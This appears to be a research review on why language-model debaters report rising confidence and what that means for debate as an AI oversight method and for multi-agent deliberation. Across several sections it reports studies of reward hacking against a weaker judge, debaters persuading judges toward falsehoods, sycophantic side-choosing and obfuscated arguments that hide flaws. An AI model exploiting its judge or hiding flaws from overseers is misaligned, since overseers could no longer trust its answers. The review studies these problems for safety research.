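The rebuttal prompt required each debater to include sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win". The debater then reported its chance of winning with those sections still in its context. A low estimate would be an odd continuation of an explanation of why its side wins.

These headings can't have caused the high confidence reported at the opening, because they were not in the opening prompt. That prompt was one-sided in a milder way, asking the debater to show why its arguments proved its side of the motion. The timing of the rise doesn't clearly support the headings as its main cause either. If they were, most of the rise should have come with the rebuttal, where they appeared. Slightly more of it came with the final speech in the cross-model debates and the standard self-debates, although the other two conditions showed the opposite.

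The prompts could still have caused the rise in some other way. The final speech had no "Why We Win" section, but its prompt asked for the strengths of the debater's case, the gaps in the opponent's response and reasons any lost points didn't matter. The rebuttal prompt was more balanced in one respect, since it also asked the debater to list weak points in its own responses.

The four-round variant, which added a second rebuttal, gives a little more evidence. Average confidence rose by only 2.4 points after the first rebuttal and by another 6.5 points over the next two speeches. QwQ-32B's confidence fell from 45 after the opening to about 32 in the middle rounds, then climbed to 58. If the model followed the rebuttal format, it explained why it was winning and then lowered its estimate. This makes it unlikely that the format's headings determine the estimate, but the figures come from only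 a few debates.

A direct test would replace the headings with neutral ones, such as "Where the debate stands", and leave everything else unchanged. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Until someone does, the headings remain a possible cause of part of the rise in confidence from the rebuttal onwards.

### Neglect of the opponent's arguments

If debaters give full weight to their own speeches and little to their opponents', their confidence should rise as the debate goes on. This neglect could also explain their high opening confidence, if they don't account for the opponent also writing a good speech. The rebuttal prompt required debaters to quote the claims they were answering, so they can't have skipped the opposing speeches entirely, but they may have given those claims little weight. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues, which found that most models fail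 to revise their conclusions after receiving contradictory information.

Later work found the opposite in models that had no side to defend. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the models advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could control its advice and apparent reliability.

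The researchers compared each change in confidence with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. If a model is 80 percent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63 percent. When Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, could not see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In the example, that would take confidence to 37 percent and reverse the model's answer. Supporting advice raised its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. GPT-4o also gave contrary advice too much weight.

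Gemma 3 12B is too sensitive to criticism, and it is a smaller version of Gemma 3 27B, the debater whose confidence rose most in the cross-model debates. This makes it hard to attribute that rise to a general insensitivity to criticism. If debaters do neglect opposing arguments, something about the debate probably causes this.

Several differences between the two experiments could matter. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers, which have to add up to 100 percent, while debaters stated a number. Kumaran's models could also change their answers and did not have to reply to the advice. A debater always wrote a reply before reporting its confidence, and it may have treated each objection as settled once it had answered it. Prasad and Nguyen could have checked this by also asking for the debater's confidence after it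 had read the opposing speech but before it replied. If confidence fell after reading and rose again after writing, the debaters would be taking the criticism into account at first, then discounting it as they wrote their replies.

### Three changes to the prompt

Prasad and Nguyen tested three prompts that might reduce escalation. They used self-debates with private reports and no stated odds for all three, so the standard self-debates are the right comparison.

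| Prompt | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-debate | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.1 |
| Consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 3.1 |
| Change perspective | 71.0 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 5.7 |
| Opponent described as highly skilled | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 | 6.7 |

All three prompts reduced the rise in confidence, and Prasad and Nguyen rank them by how much they reduced it. But the final level also matters, since confidence can rise less because it starts higher. A debater that starts and ends at 80 is no better calibrated than one that climbs from 70 to 80.

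Asking debaters to consider why their opponent could win had the clearest effect. Their confidence rose 8 points less than in the standard self-debates, starting 3 points higher and finishing 5 points lower. The rise was smaller for nine of the ten models, and final confidence was lower for seven. The neglect explanation predicts this, since the prompt supplied the consideration that debaters were supposedly leaving out. The debaters may instead have taken the instruction as a hint to give modest numbers, but that should have lowered their opening reports too, and those were slightly higher.

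The result doesn't distinguish neglect of the opposing speeches from the effect of the headings. A debater that has to think about losing may weigh those speeches better, or the instruction may offset the effect of a section on why it wins. Even with this prompt, the two copies' final confidence reports added up to 140 percent on average, so most of the overconfidence remained.

The change-of-perspective prompt, which used a published method of having a model reason about a question from another point of view, did not reduce overconfidence. Debaters given this prompt finished with confidence 1.5 points higher than those in the standard self-debates, and their confidence rose less only because it started 7 points higher. Six of the ten models finished lower than in the standard self-debates, but DeepSeek's chat model finished 20 points higher and Gemini 2.0 Flash 16 points higher. Prasad and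 Nguyen suggest that a third-person perspective works less well than a first- or second-person one. The debaters still had an assigned side and could see their own speeches, so this test doesn't show what confidence they would have reported from outside the debate.

Telling debaters that their opponent is highly skilled tests whether they are confident because they underrate an opponent they know little about. If so, the description should have lowered their opening reports, but these were almost the same as in the standard self-debates. A model could consider itself highly skilled too, but that would justify reporting 50, not 64. The final average was 4.6 points lower than in the standard self-debates. This was nearly as low as with the prompt about why the opponent could win, although Prasad and Nguyen call the skilled-opponent prompt less effective. About two-thirds of the reduction came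 from Gemma 3 27B, which finished at 53 instead of 86. Without Gemma, the reduction would have been about 2 points.

None of the three prompts brought the final average below 70, whereas telling debaters that the odds were even brought it down to 57.

### Confidence in a model's own text

An authorship effect occurs when raters score a text higher because they wrote it, whichever side it supports. If models show this effect, a debater would overrate its own speeches even without any bias toward its assigned side.

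Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found such an effect in quiz answers, which they call "ownership bias". They showed a model a question with one of the four possible answers, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They did this for every option, so the model had not chosen most of the answers presented as its own.

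On average, the six models stated percentages 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model. Gemma 3 27B, the only one of the six that had also taken part in the debates, showed a difference of 32 points. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 separately and found a difference of 11 points.

Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total was between about 198 and 315 percent for the model's own answers and between 135 and 243 percent for the user's. Models therefore overrate answers even when the answers are the user's, and they overrate their own more.

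Kumaran and colleagues found a similar effect with a different method. Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5 percent when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information. When the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed its mind in 33.2 percent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. The visible answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change its mind only when it was presented as Gemma's own.

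The same effect is less certain in debates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own answer because it assumes it would have chosen another one if it had been unsure. This assumption is reasonable for a quiz answer, since a model that gets three-quarters of questions right has good reason to prefer an answer it chose to one picked at random. It failed in the experiment because the researchers had attributed to the model an answer it didn't choose. But a debater is assigned its side, so a speech for the motion is no evidence that the model finds the motion convincing. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested only questions with objectively correct answers and leave open whether the effect extends to more subjective tasks.

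An authorship effect also explains the rise in confidence only if it grows during the debate. A debater's own text kept growing, but its share of the speeches the debater could see fell from 100 percent to 67 and then 60 percent. Confidence should rise if the effect depends on the amount of text and fall if it depends on the share. Neither study measured this.

In the self-debates, the same model wrote both sides' speeches, so a debater that favored its own style or way of arguing should have favored its opponent's speeches too. Yet confidence rose by about 11 points in the standard self-debates, compared with about 10 in the cross-model debates. A preference for familiar writing therefore probably contributes little to the increase. If authorship matters in debates, its effect more likely depends on which speeches the conversation presents as the debater's own, as it did in the quizzes.

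### The assigned side

If being assigned a side is enough to bias a debater, the debater would overrate its case even if someone else had written all the speeches. People randomly assigned a side do come to favour it, but there is little evidence that language models do the same.

The closest comparison is *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026), a study of posts on r/ChangeMyView, where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Chen, Chen and Li collected 3,016 pairs of replies to these posts. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged each reply in two ways. In the first-person version, the model played the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer version, it predicted whether the reply would change the poster's view.

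All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers than when playing the poster. The shift was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which, judging by its error rates, accepted about 80 percent of replies as the poster and 20 percent as an observer. The correct figure was 50 percent. A model playing the poster had a position to hold but had not written the post, so this comes close to testing the effect of an assigned side without authorship. If having a side were enough to make models resist criticism, they should have accepted fewer replies as the poster than as observers.

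But playing the poster on r/ChangeMyView is very different from debating, because the poster has invited people to change their mind and nobody told the model to win. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference they found to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to, because the model faces the challenge directly when it plays the poster. A debater also faces its opponent's arguments directly, but it is instructed to rebut them. The study shows that a first-person role does not make models stubborn by itself, but leaves open whether an instruction to defend a side does.

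Researchers have also looked for motivated reasoning in models, which aims at a conclusion chosen in advance instead of an accurate one. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models. When the prompt did not give the models a persona to adopt, they did not appear to reason in the motivated way that people do. This suggests that models don't bring the bias to every task, but a debater's instructions give it a conclusion to reach.

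A role can affect a model's conclusions as well as its tone. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model scored 33 percent lower on reasoning tasks, on average, when it played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied person. The drop came from false assumptions about disabled people, not from reasoning towards a particular conclusion, so it does not show that a role makes a model favour its own side. The models tested are also now old.

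An assigned side stays constant throughout the debate, as does the general tendency to give high numbers, so it could explain the rise in confidence only if it also affected how the debater weighed each new speech. For instance, it might make every rebuttal look stronger than the argument it answered.

### Separating side from authorship

The 2025 experiment can't show whether being assigned a side or writing speeches for it contributed more to the debaters' growing confidence, because every debater wrote speeches only for its own side and none judged those speeches after giving up that side.

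A simple formula shows what is missing. Suppose a model reads a debate and estimates the proposition's chance of winning as

*r* = *m* + *g* + *sS* + *aA*

Here, *m* is the estimate the model would give as a neutral reader with no bias, and *g* is its general lean towards high numbers. *S* is 1 if the experimenter assigns it the proposition, −1 if the opposition and 0 if neither. *A* is 1 if it wrote the proposition's speeches, −1 if it wrote the opposition's and 0 if it wrote neither. The side-assignment effect has strength *s*, and the authorship effect has strength *a*.

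In the 2025 experiment, *S* and *A* were always equal. In the standard self-debates, the debaters' average estimates of their own chances of winning exceeded 50 by 14 points after the opening speech and by 25 points after the final one. These two excesses are estimates of *g* + *s* + *a*, and any way of dividing the total among the three terms fits the data equally well.

An experiment could separate the effects of a reader's assigned side and of having written the speeches by varying the two independently. Readers assigned to either side, or to none, would judge speeches they had written for each side and speeches they had not written. The table shows the proposition's estimated chance of winning in an even debate if *g* is 0, *s* is 10 and *a* is 15.

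| Reader's assigned side | Wrote for the proposition | Wrote neither side | Wrote for the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| None | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Opposition | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The 2025 experiment covers only the top left and bottom right cells, where both debaters give their own side 75. Those two cells would be the same if *s* were 25 and *a* were 0, or the reverse, but every other cell except the central one would change. To measure *g*, the experimenter would take the neutral readers who wrote nothing and ask half of them for the opposition's chance of winning instead. If the two groups' average answers add up to more than 100 percent, the excess is twice the lean.

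Researchers could build most of the cells from existing transcripts. As in the quiz experiment, they could place a speech either in the model's own turn or in a message from someone else. To have a model judge speeches it wrote for the side it now opposes, they could tell a debater after the rebuttals that it will argue for its opponent in the final speech. They should also compare speeches the model wrote with speeches only attributed to it in the conversation, since the two may have different effects. The nine cells would also show whether the effects of authorship and assigned side simply add up. They might not if, for instance, models overrate their own speeches only while they have to defend them.

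To explain escalation, the researchers would have to repeat the measurements after each round, with every reader seeing the same speeches and answering the same neutrally worded question. If *a* grew while *s* stayed the same, the debaters' own writing would be causing the rise. If neither grew, the cause would more likely be the original prompts or the timing of the reports. The cost would be modest, since Prasad and Nguyen report that generating all the debates cost about $13.

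### Debaters that also served as jurors

Some of the comparison may be possible without new debates. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's chat model both took part in the cross-model debates and also sat on the jury that judged them, where they had no side to argue. Each model debated twelve times, six times on each side, and two copies of it judged every debate, so each gave 24 verdicts on debates in which it had argued. Prasad and Nguyen state that they provide the transcripts with their code, and their dataset includes each juror's verdict.

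Final confidence reports in these debates averaged 92.8 for QwQ-32B and 80.0 for DeepSeek's chat model. If QwQ-32B, as a juror, picked its own side in only about half of its debates, it would be far more confident as a debater than its judgment as a juror supports. A general bias toward its own arguments could not explain that gap. If it nearly always picked its own side, its confidence might reflect that bias, because it writes arguments it rates as convincing and predicts that the jury will agree.

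The comparison would still be rough. The jurors had read the opponent's final speech, which the debaters had not, and were told to define confidence as the margin of victory instead of the probability of winning. With only twelve debates per model, chance could easily move the share of wins by 14 points either way. The jurors also had no side or speeches of their own to defend, so a difference between juror and debater would combine the effects of side and authorship, which only the crossed experiment could separate.

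## What it means for debate as a way of supervising AI

Debaters' overconfidence, whatever its cause, would be most serious if developers relied on debates to supervise AI systems. How much harm it could do depends on whether the method uses only the debaters' speeches or, as in some versions, their probabilities too.

### How verdicts train the debaters

In debate for oversight, the judge's verdict is a training signal. After each debate, the developer adjusts the models so that the winner's way of arguing becomes more likely and the loser's less likely. Over many debates the models learn to say whatever wins, so the method produces truthful models only if the truth usually wins. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they hope each debater will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. After training, a model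 can answer questions without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but can check the claim about the expedited service without comparing everything about the two places.

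Debate can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion and gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The first debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 30 rounds, the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime and whether the counts add up.

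In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the judge recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. These debaters were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move, so they did not have to guess what would persuade it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a language model this way. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. When the judge worked alone, the stronger model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the stronger model reached a higher peak accuracy.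 The researchers warn that without constraints on the debaters, the critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

### The argument from overconfidence, and a reply

The argument that overconfident debaters undermine this method has four premises:

1. A debate reveals the truth only if the debater with the worse case recognises good objections and then drops the point, concedes or argues less forcefully.
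2. Debaters with an assigned side fail to recognise good objections, since they grow more confident while reading the case against them.
3. This misjudgment affects what they do. They keep pressing refuted points and sound as certain as before.
4. The judge can't allow for this, so false answers win more often, and training then rewards the debaters for them.

The second premise has the most support, although the evidence comes from early-2025 models debating policy. Even in those debates, a debater's rising estimate of its chance of winning doesn't prove that it missed the objections, because it may have identified them and predicted that the judge would miss them.

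The basic debate method relies on the opponent to expose a bad argument, so the first premise is wrong about it. In the digit experiment, the dishonest debater never gave up its false answer, and the honest one still usually won.

If a debater privately misjudges its chances of winning, the error does no direct harm, because the basic method of debate never uses the estimate. The judge doesn't see it, and the reward depends only on the verdict. Some training algorithms do predict the reward in advance, but they fit the prediction to actual verdicts instead of asking the debater. The debater doesn't need the estimate either, because in a debate of fixed length it should make the best case it can whatever its chances.

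This is a strong reply, but if the reward ignores the model's private confidence number, training on verdicts creates no incentive to correct it. A developer who later wanted to use the number couldn't assume that thousands of debates had made it accurate.

The reply also fails if the error affects more than the private report. Debaters might word their speeches more confidently, or decide badly when the rules let them concede or choose a side. A judge that is a copy of a debater might share its errors, and some versions of debate require debaters to give probabilities. Four studies of judges and persuasion provide evidence on the first three possibilities, but only indirect evidence about debaters' confidence, because none of them measured how likely debaters thought they were to win. Prasad and Nguyen did, so theirs is the only direct evidence.

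### Confident wording

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested whether a model would choose a forcefully argued false answer over a correct one. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, while another defended a false answer with emotion and without admitting any doubt. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose one, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with answers limited to between 30 and 300 words.

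They counted how often the judge chose the falsehood, and also weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

If a judge is wrong once with a confidence of 0.9 and right three times with a confidence of 0.5, its plain error rate is 25 percent, but its error rate weighted by confidence is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5 percent. For most models, the weighted error was lowest when answers were about 90 to 120 words long. The judges were usually less confident in their wrong judgments, but Phi-4, one of the largest models tested, remained fairly confident when it was wrong.

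These results show that small models sometimes accept forceful falsehoods. They don't show how much the forceful wording contributed, because the false answer was always argued forcefully and the true one neutrally. To isolate the effect of wording, the experiment would also need neutral falsehoods and forceful truths. The neutral debater also had no chance to reply, although the central claim behind debate is about refuting lies.

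In a debate between two overconfident models, both sides would presumably sound certain. That wouldn't favour the liar in particular, but the judge could no longer use hedging to identify the weaker argument. It is unknown whether a debater's privately reported confidence affects its wording. As a first test, readers who can't see the private reports could rate how certain each speech in the 2025 experiment's transcripts sounds. Researchers could then check whether the ratings rise with reported confidence and whether certain-sounding speeches win more often.

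### Human and AI judges

The fourth premise depends on how good the judge is. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, in speeches of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants in the five experiments were not experts, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. They chose between the two statements before reading anything and again afterwards.

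Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a control condition, a single model argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions. This made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance.

The improvement is more encouraging than the final accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, chance could move the result by about 10 points either way, so 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. But the judges started out worse than guessing, and the debates corrected many more wrong answers than they introduced.

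The human judges were right more often when they were more confident in their judgments. In two of the experiments, 61.3 percent of the judges who read debates were right. Among judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6 percent of the total, three-quarters were right.

The researchers showed the same debates to AI judges. The following results come from judges that had no assigned belief.

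| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline are clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of these judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did. Gemma's decline is more worrying, because a small model that usually started with the right answer did no better than guessing after reading both sides.

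The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. They call this tentative, because people and models differ in more than capability. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

Nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.5 is overconfident when it debates. If it is, human judges still improved. The results for AI judges show that a debate can mislead a judge, but they don't show that the debaters' confidence was the cause, because a well-calibrated debater assigned a false claim would also have tried to make it convincing.

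### Conceding and choosing a side

Irving and colleagues describe a debate as ending when one debater no longer believes it can change the judge's mind and resigns. An overconfident debater would resign too late or not at all. In a simple win-or-lose contest, however, even a well-calibrated debater would continue, because resigning means certain defeat and another speech might still persuade the judge. Overconfidence therefore makes no difference to the choice in such a contest.

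A debater's overconfidence would matter if the rules rewarded early concessions to save the judge's time. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a concession −0.5. With a chance *p* of winning, continuing is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, so the debater should concede if *p* is below 25 percent. A debater that has a 10 percent chance but believes it has an 80 percent chance would continue, and would score 0.3 points less on average than if it conceded. Training with this scoring would push debaters to concede more often when they are losing, although it might still not change the confidence they report.

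Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it. If one debater claims to know the answer to an unanswerable question, the other can win by showing that nobody could know. If both are overconfident, they might not try this, and the judge has to choose between two unfounded answers. This is one of the few cases where having two overconfident debaters is worse than having one.

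In the original proposal, debaters also choose which answer to defend. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for its opinion on 300 moral and other subjective questions, five times each and in reworded versions, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. Before a debate, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's opinion and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like.

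A debater that generally overestimates its chances of winning can still choose the right side for itself. If its chances are 55 percent on one side and 45 percent on the other, and it believes they are 75 and 65, it still prefers the first. Confidence that grows during the debate comes too late to affect the choice. This experiment instead raises the worry that models choosing the side they expect to win with may end up defending what the judge already believes, even if they disagree with it.

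When Carro and colleagues had the models argue both sides, this time in front of a judge with no described opinions, the models were more persuasive on the side they agreed with. This seems to support the claim that lying is harder than telling the truth, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also a language model and may have favored those arguments because it shared many of the debaters' opinions. Another model, comparing arguments in pairs, rated those that went against the debater's opinion as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

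### A judge that is a copy of the debaters

Developers may use a copy of the debater as the judge because it takes no extra work to build. The copy has no side to defend and reads both speeches as text written by others, so it won't necessarily share the overconfidence that comes from arguing a side. But it probably shares the debater's factual mistakes. If both models treat the same false claim as true, the judge will be easy to convince when the debater defends that claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2024 finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate can reduce accuracy when the judge is the same model as the debaters.

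*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) measured how far copies of a model can shift its opinion by debating each other. The model rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading four speeches in which two copies argued for and against it. Most of the statements came from a political questionnaire. Others were conspiracy theories or nonsense, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

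The average shift ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2 72B, less than its ratings varied when the question was repeated, to 8.8 points for the smallest Llama model. GPT-4 shifted by 2.5 points. In a second version, the researchers told the copy that defended the model's original opinion to argue badly. Mistral Large's average shift then grew from 1.9 to 4.8 points, so the quality of the arguments affected its ratings. The smallest Llama model shifted by 8.9 points, almost the same as after a fair debate, so its ratings changed after reading a debate but hardly depended on how well each side argued.

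Rennard and colleagues recorded the reader's opinions but not the debaters' expectations, and most of the statements in their study have no correct answer. Their results show that copies of some models are very easy to sway, but can't show whether confident debaters sway them towards falsehoods.

### Debaters that must state probabilities

Irving and colleagues already considered requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and an opponent could unfairly discredit the whole case by attacking one of them. Under this requirement, the opponent would be allowed to attack a weak point only if the debater had stated too much confidence in it.

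In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) build their method around such probabilities. They wanted to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. For example, a debater claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which. Earlier versions of debate required the opponent to identify the false claim, so the dishonest debater usually won.

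In prover-estimator debate, one model, the prover, makes and defends a claim, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It also divides the claim into smaller ones that would settle it.
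3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each smaller claim true or false, which determines whether the current claim holds. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 on it.
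6. In the last round, the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The payment to the prover in each round is

weight × *a* × (*z* − *p*)

where *p* is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and *z* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not. The prover's prediction, *a*, is −1 for "too high", 1 for "too low" and 0 for "about right". Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The weight grows from round to round, so that an honest prover can make up for early losses when the estimator is finally caught.

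Suppose the estimator gives a claim an 80 percent chance, and the claim is true only if two smaller claims are both true. If the estimator then treats the smaller claims as independent and gives each a 70 percent chance, the original claim has only a 49 percent chance. A prover that predicted "too high" gains 0.31 on average, before weighting, without any human judgment.

An estimator could avoid this by exaggerating consistently, for instance by giving the two smaller claims 90 percent each and the main claim 81 percent. If one of the smaller claims is false, the prover can pursue it until a person judges the last step. An estimator that still gives it 90 percent then loses 0.9 at the highest weight.

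The scoring corrects inflated estimates if the prover can tell which way they are wrong. If claims of a certain kind are true with frequency *q*, and the prover knows whether *p* is above or below *q*, the estimator loses |*p* − *q*| on average in the last round, so it does best by reporting *q*. This encourages accuracy because the prover sees the probability before choosing a direction. The formula alone isn't a proper scoring rule, since against a prover that always said "too high" the estimator should report 0. A general lean towards high numbers would be especially easy to exploit because the prover wouldn't need to know anything about the subject.

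If neither side can tell where the error is, the estimator receives almost no penalty. This solves the problem with the prime number, because the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 percent chance of containing no factor and still be certain that one of them contains a factor. It correctly rejects the prover's claim, and the prover can't find a range where the estimator is badly wrong.

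Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained this way learns to answer almost all questions correctly. One condition is that small errors about the parts of an argument have only small effects on its conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug meets this condition if two-thirds of them do, because a few flawed studies won't change the majority. A long proof in which every step is essential may not meet it, and the method would then reject the proof even if it were correct. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by redefining this condition.

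The proof doesn't show that current language models would make good estimators, and the paper includes no experiments with them. The rewards improve an estimator only if a developer trains it on them. The amount of computation the proof allows the estimator grows about eightfold with each additional smaller claim in a round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the estimator several times as often as the prover. They also suggest taking its probabilities from repeated answers, or from the likelihood the model assigns to the word "true", so the estimator needn't state a number.

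### Winning and being right

The estimator's probabilities concern whether claims are true, whereas the debaters in the 2025 experiment estimated whether they would win. A debater's chance of winning depends on the judge as well as on the truth. If a judge picks the true answer with probability *a*, and a debater thinks its own answer is true with probability *q*, its chance of winning is

*w* = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

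provided that it knows nothing else about the judge or the speeches.

The human judges were right 57.6 percent of the time (*a* = 0.576). A debater certain that its answer was true should therefore have expected to win 57.6 percent of the time, and one certain that its answer was false 42.4 percent, a difference of only 15 points. If a judge is right half the time, *w* is 50 percent whatever the debater believes about its answer. A debater that has read the speeches can make a better forecast, but part of what it has learned is which side is more persuasive.

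With a prejudiced judge, a debater can be likely to win even when defending a false statement. When the researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a false belief about the topic, it chose the true statement after only 8.1 percent of debates. A debater with perfectly calibrated estimates of its chance of winning would have reported an average of 92 percent when defending the falsehood and 8 percent when defending the truth. Both reports would have been honest, but anyone who treated them as evidence of truth would have trusted the wrong debater nearly every time.

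A high chance of winning isn't evidence that a debater is honest, and a developer who rewarded it would encourage debaters to tell judges what the judges already believe. Improving the debaters' calibration wouldn't help, because a debater that predicts the verdict more accurately also predicts the judge's mistakes more accurately.

Asking a debater for both its chance of winning and the chance that its answer is true would be more useful. If it gave itself a 90 percent chance of winning but its answer a 10 percent chance of being true, the developer would have reason to expect the judge to make a mistake. But a model trained to win has no incentive to report this if the developer would then overturn the verdict. The developer could reward accurate estimates of truth on questions with known answers, but would have to rely on the model remaining honest on the questions debate is meant for,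 whose answers nobody can check.

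## What it means for groups of models that deliberate

Some groups of deliberating models use their members' stated confidence to settle on an answer, so inflated confidence can change the result directly. Deliberating groups also lack the judge who, in a debate for oversight, can ignore the debaters' probabilities. The size of the effect depends on how the group combines its members' answers.

### Three ways to combine answers

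The simplest way to combine models' answers is a majority vote, in which each model answers alone and the most common answer wins. If five models are each right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. Inflated confidence has no effect because every vote counts equally. Shared mistakes do more harm, since five models that always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one.

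In the second method, the models read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own, and usually vote at the end. A model's confidence can affect the result here by persuading others to switch answers. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) encourages this with a prompt that tells each model to pay special attention to the others' confidence scores as a sign of reliability. If one model inflates its scores, this prompt makes the others more likely to adopt its mistakes.

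The third method is a formula that weights each answer according to the model's stated confidence. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that some systems also use confidence earlier, to decide whether the models should deliberate. If a group deliberates only when the first model's confidence is below 90, a first model that habitually reports 95 will never trigger deliberation.

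### Pooling by log-odds

One standard formula for combining the models' confidence adds up log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50 percent, 1.4 for 80 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent. On a yes-or-no question, the group adds the log-odds for the models that answer yes and subtracts those for the models that answer no. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, and the models are calibrated and have independent evidence, the total is the log-odds of the correct combined probability of yes.

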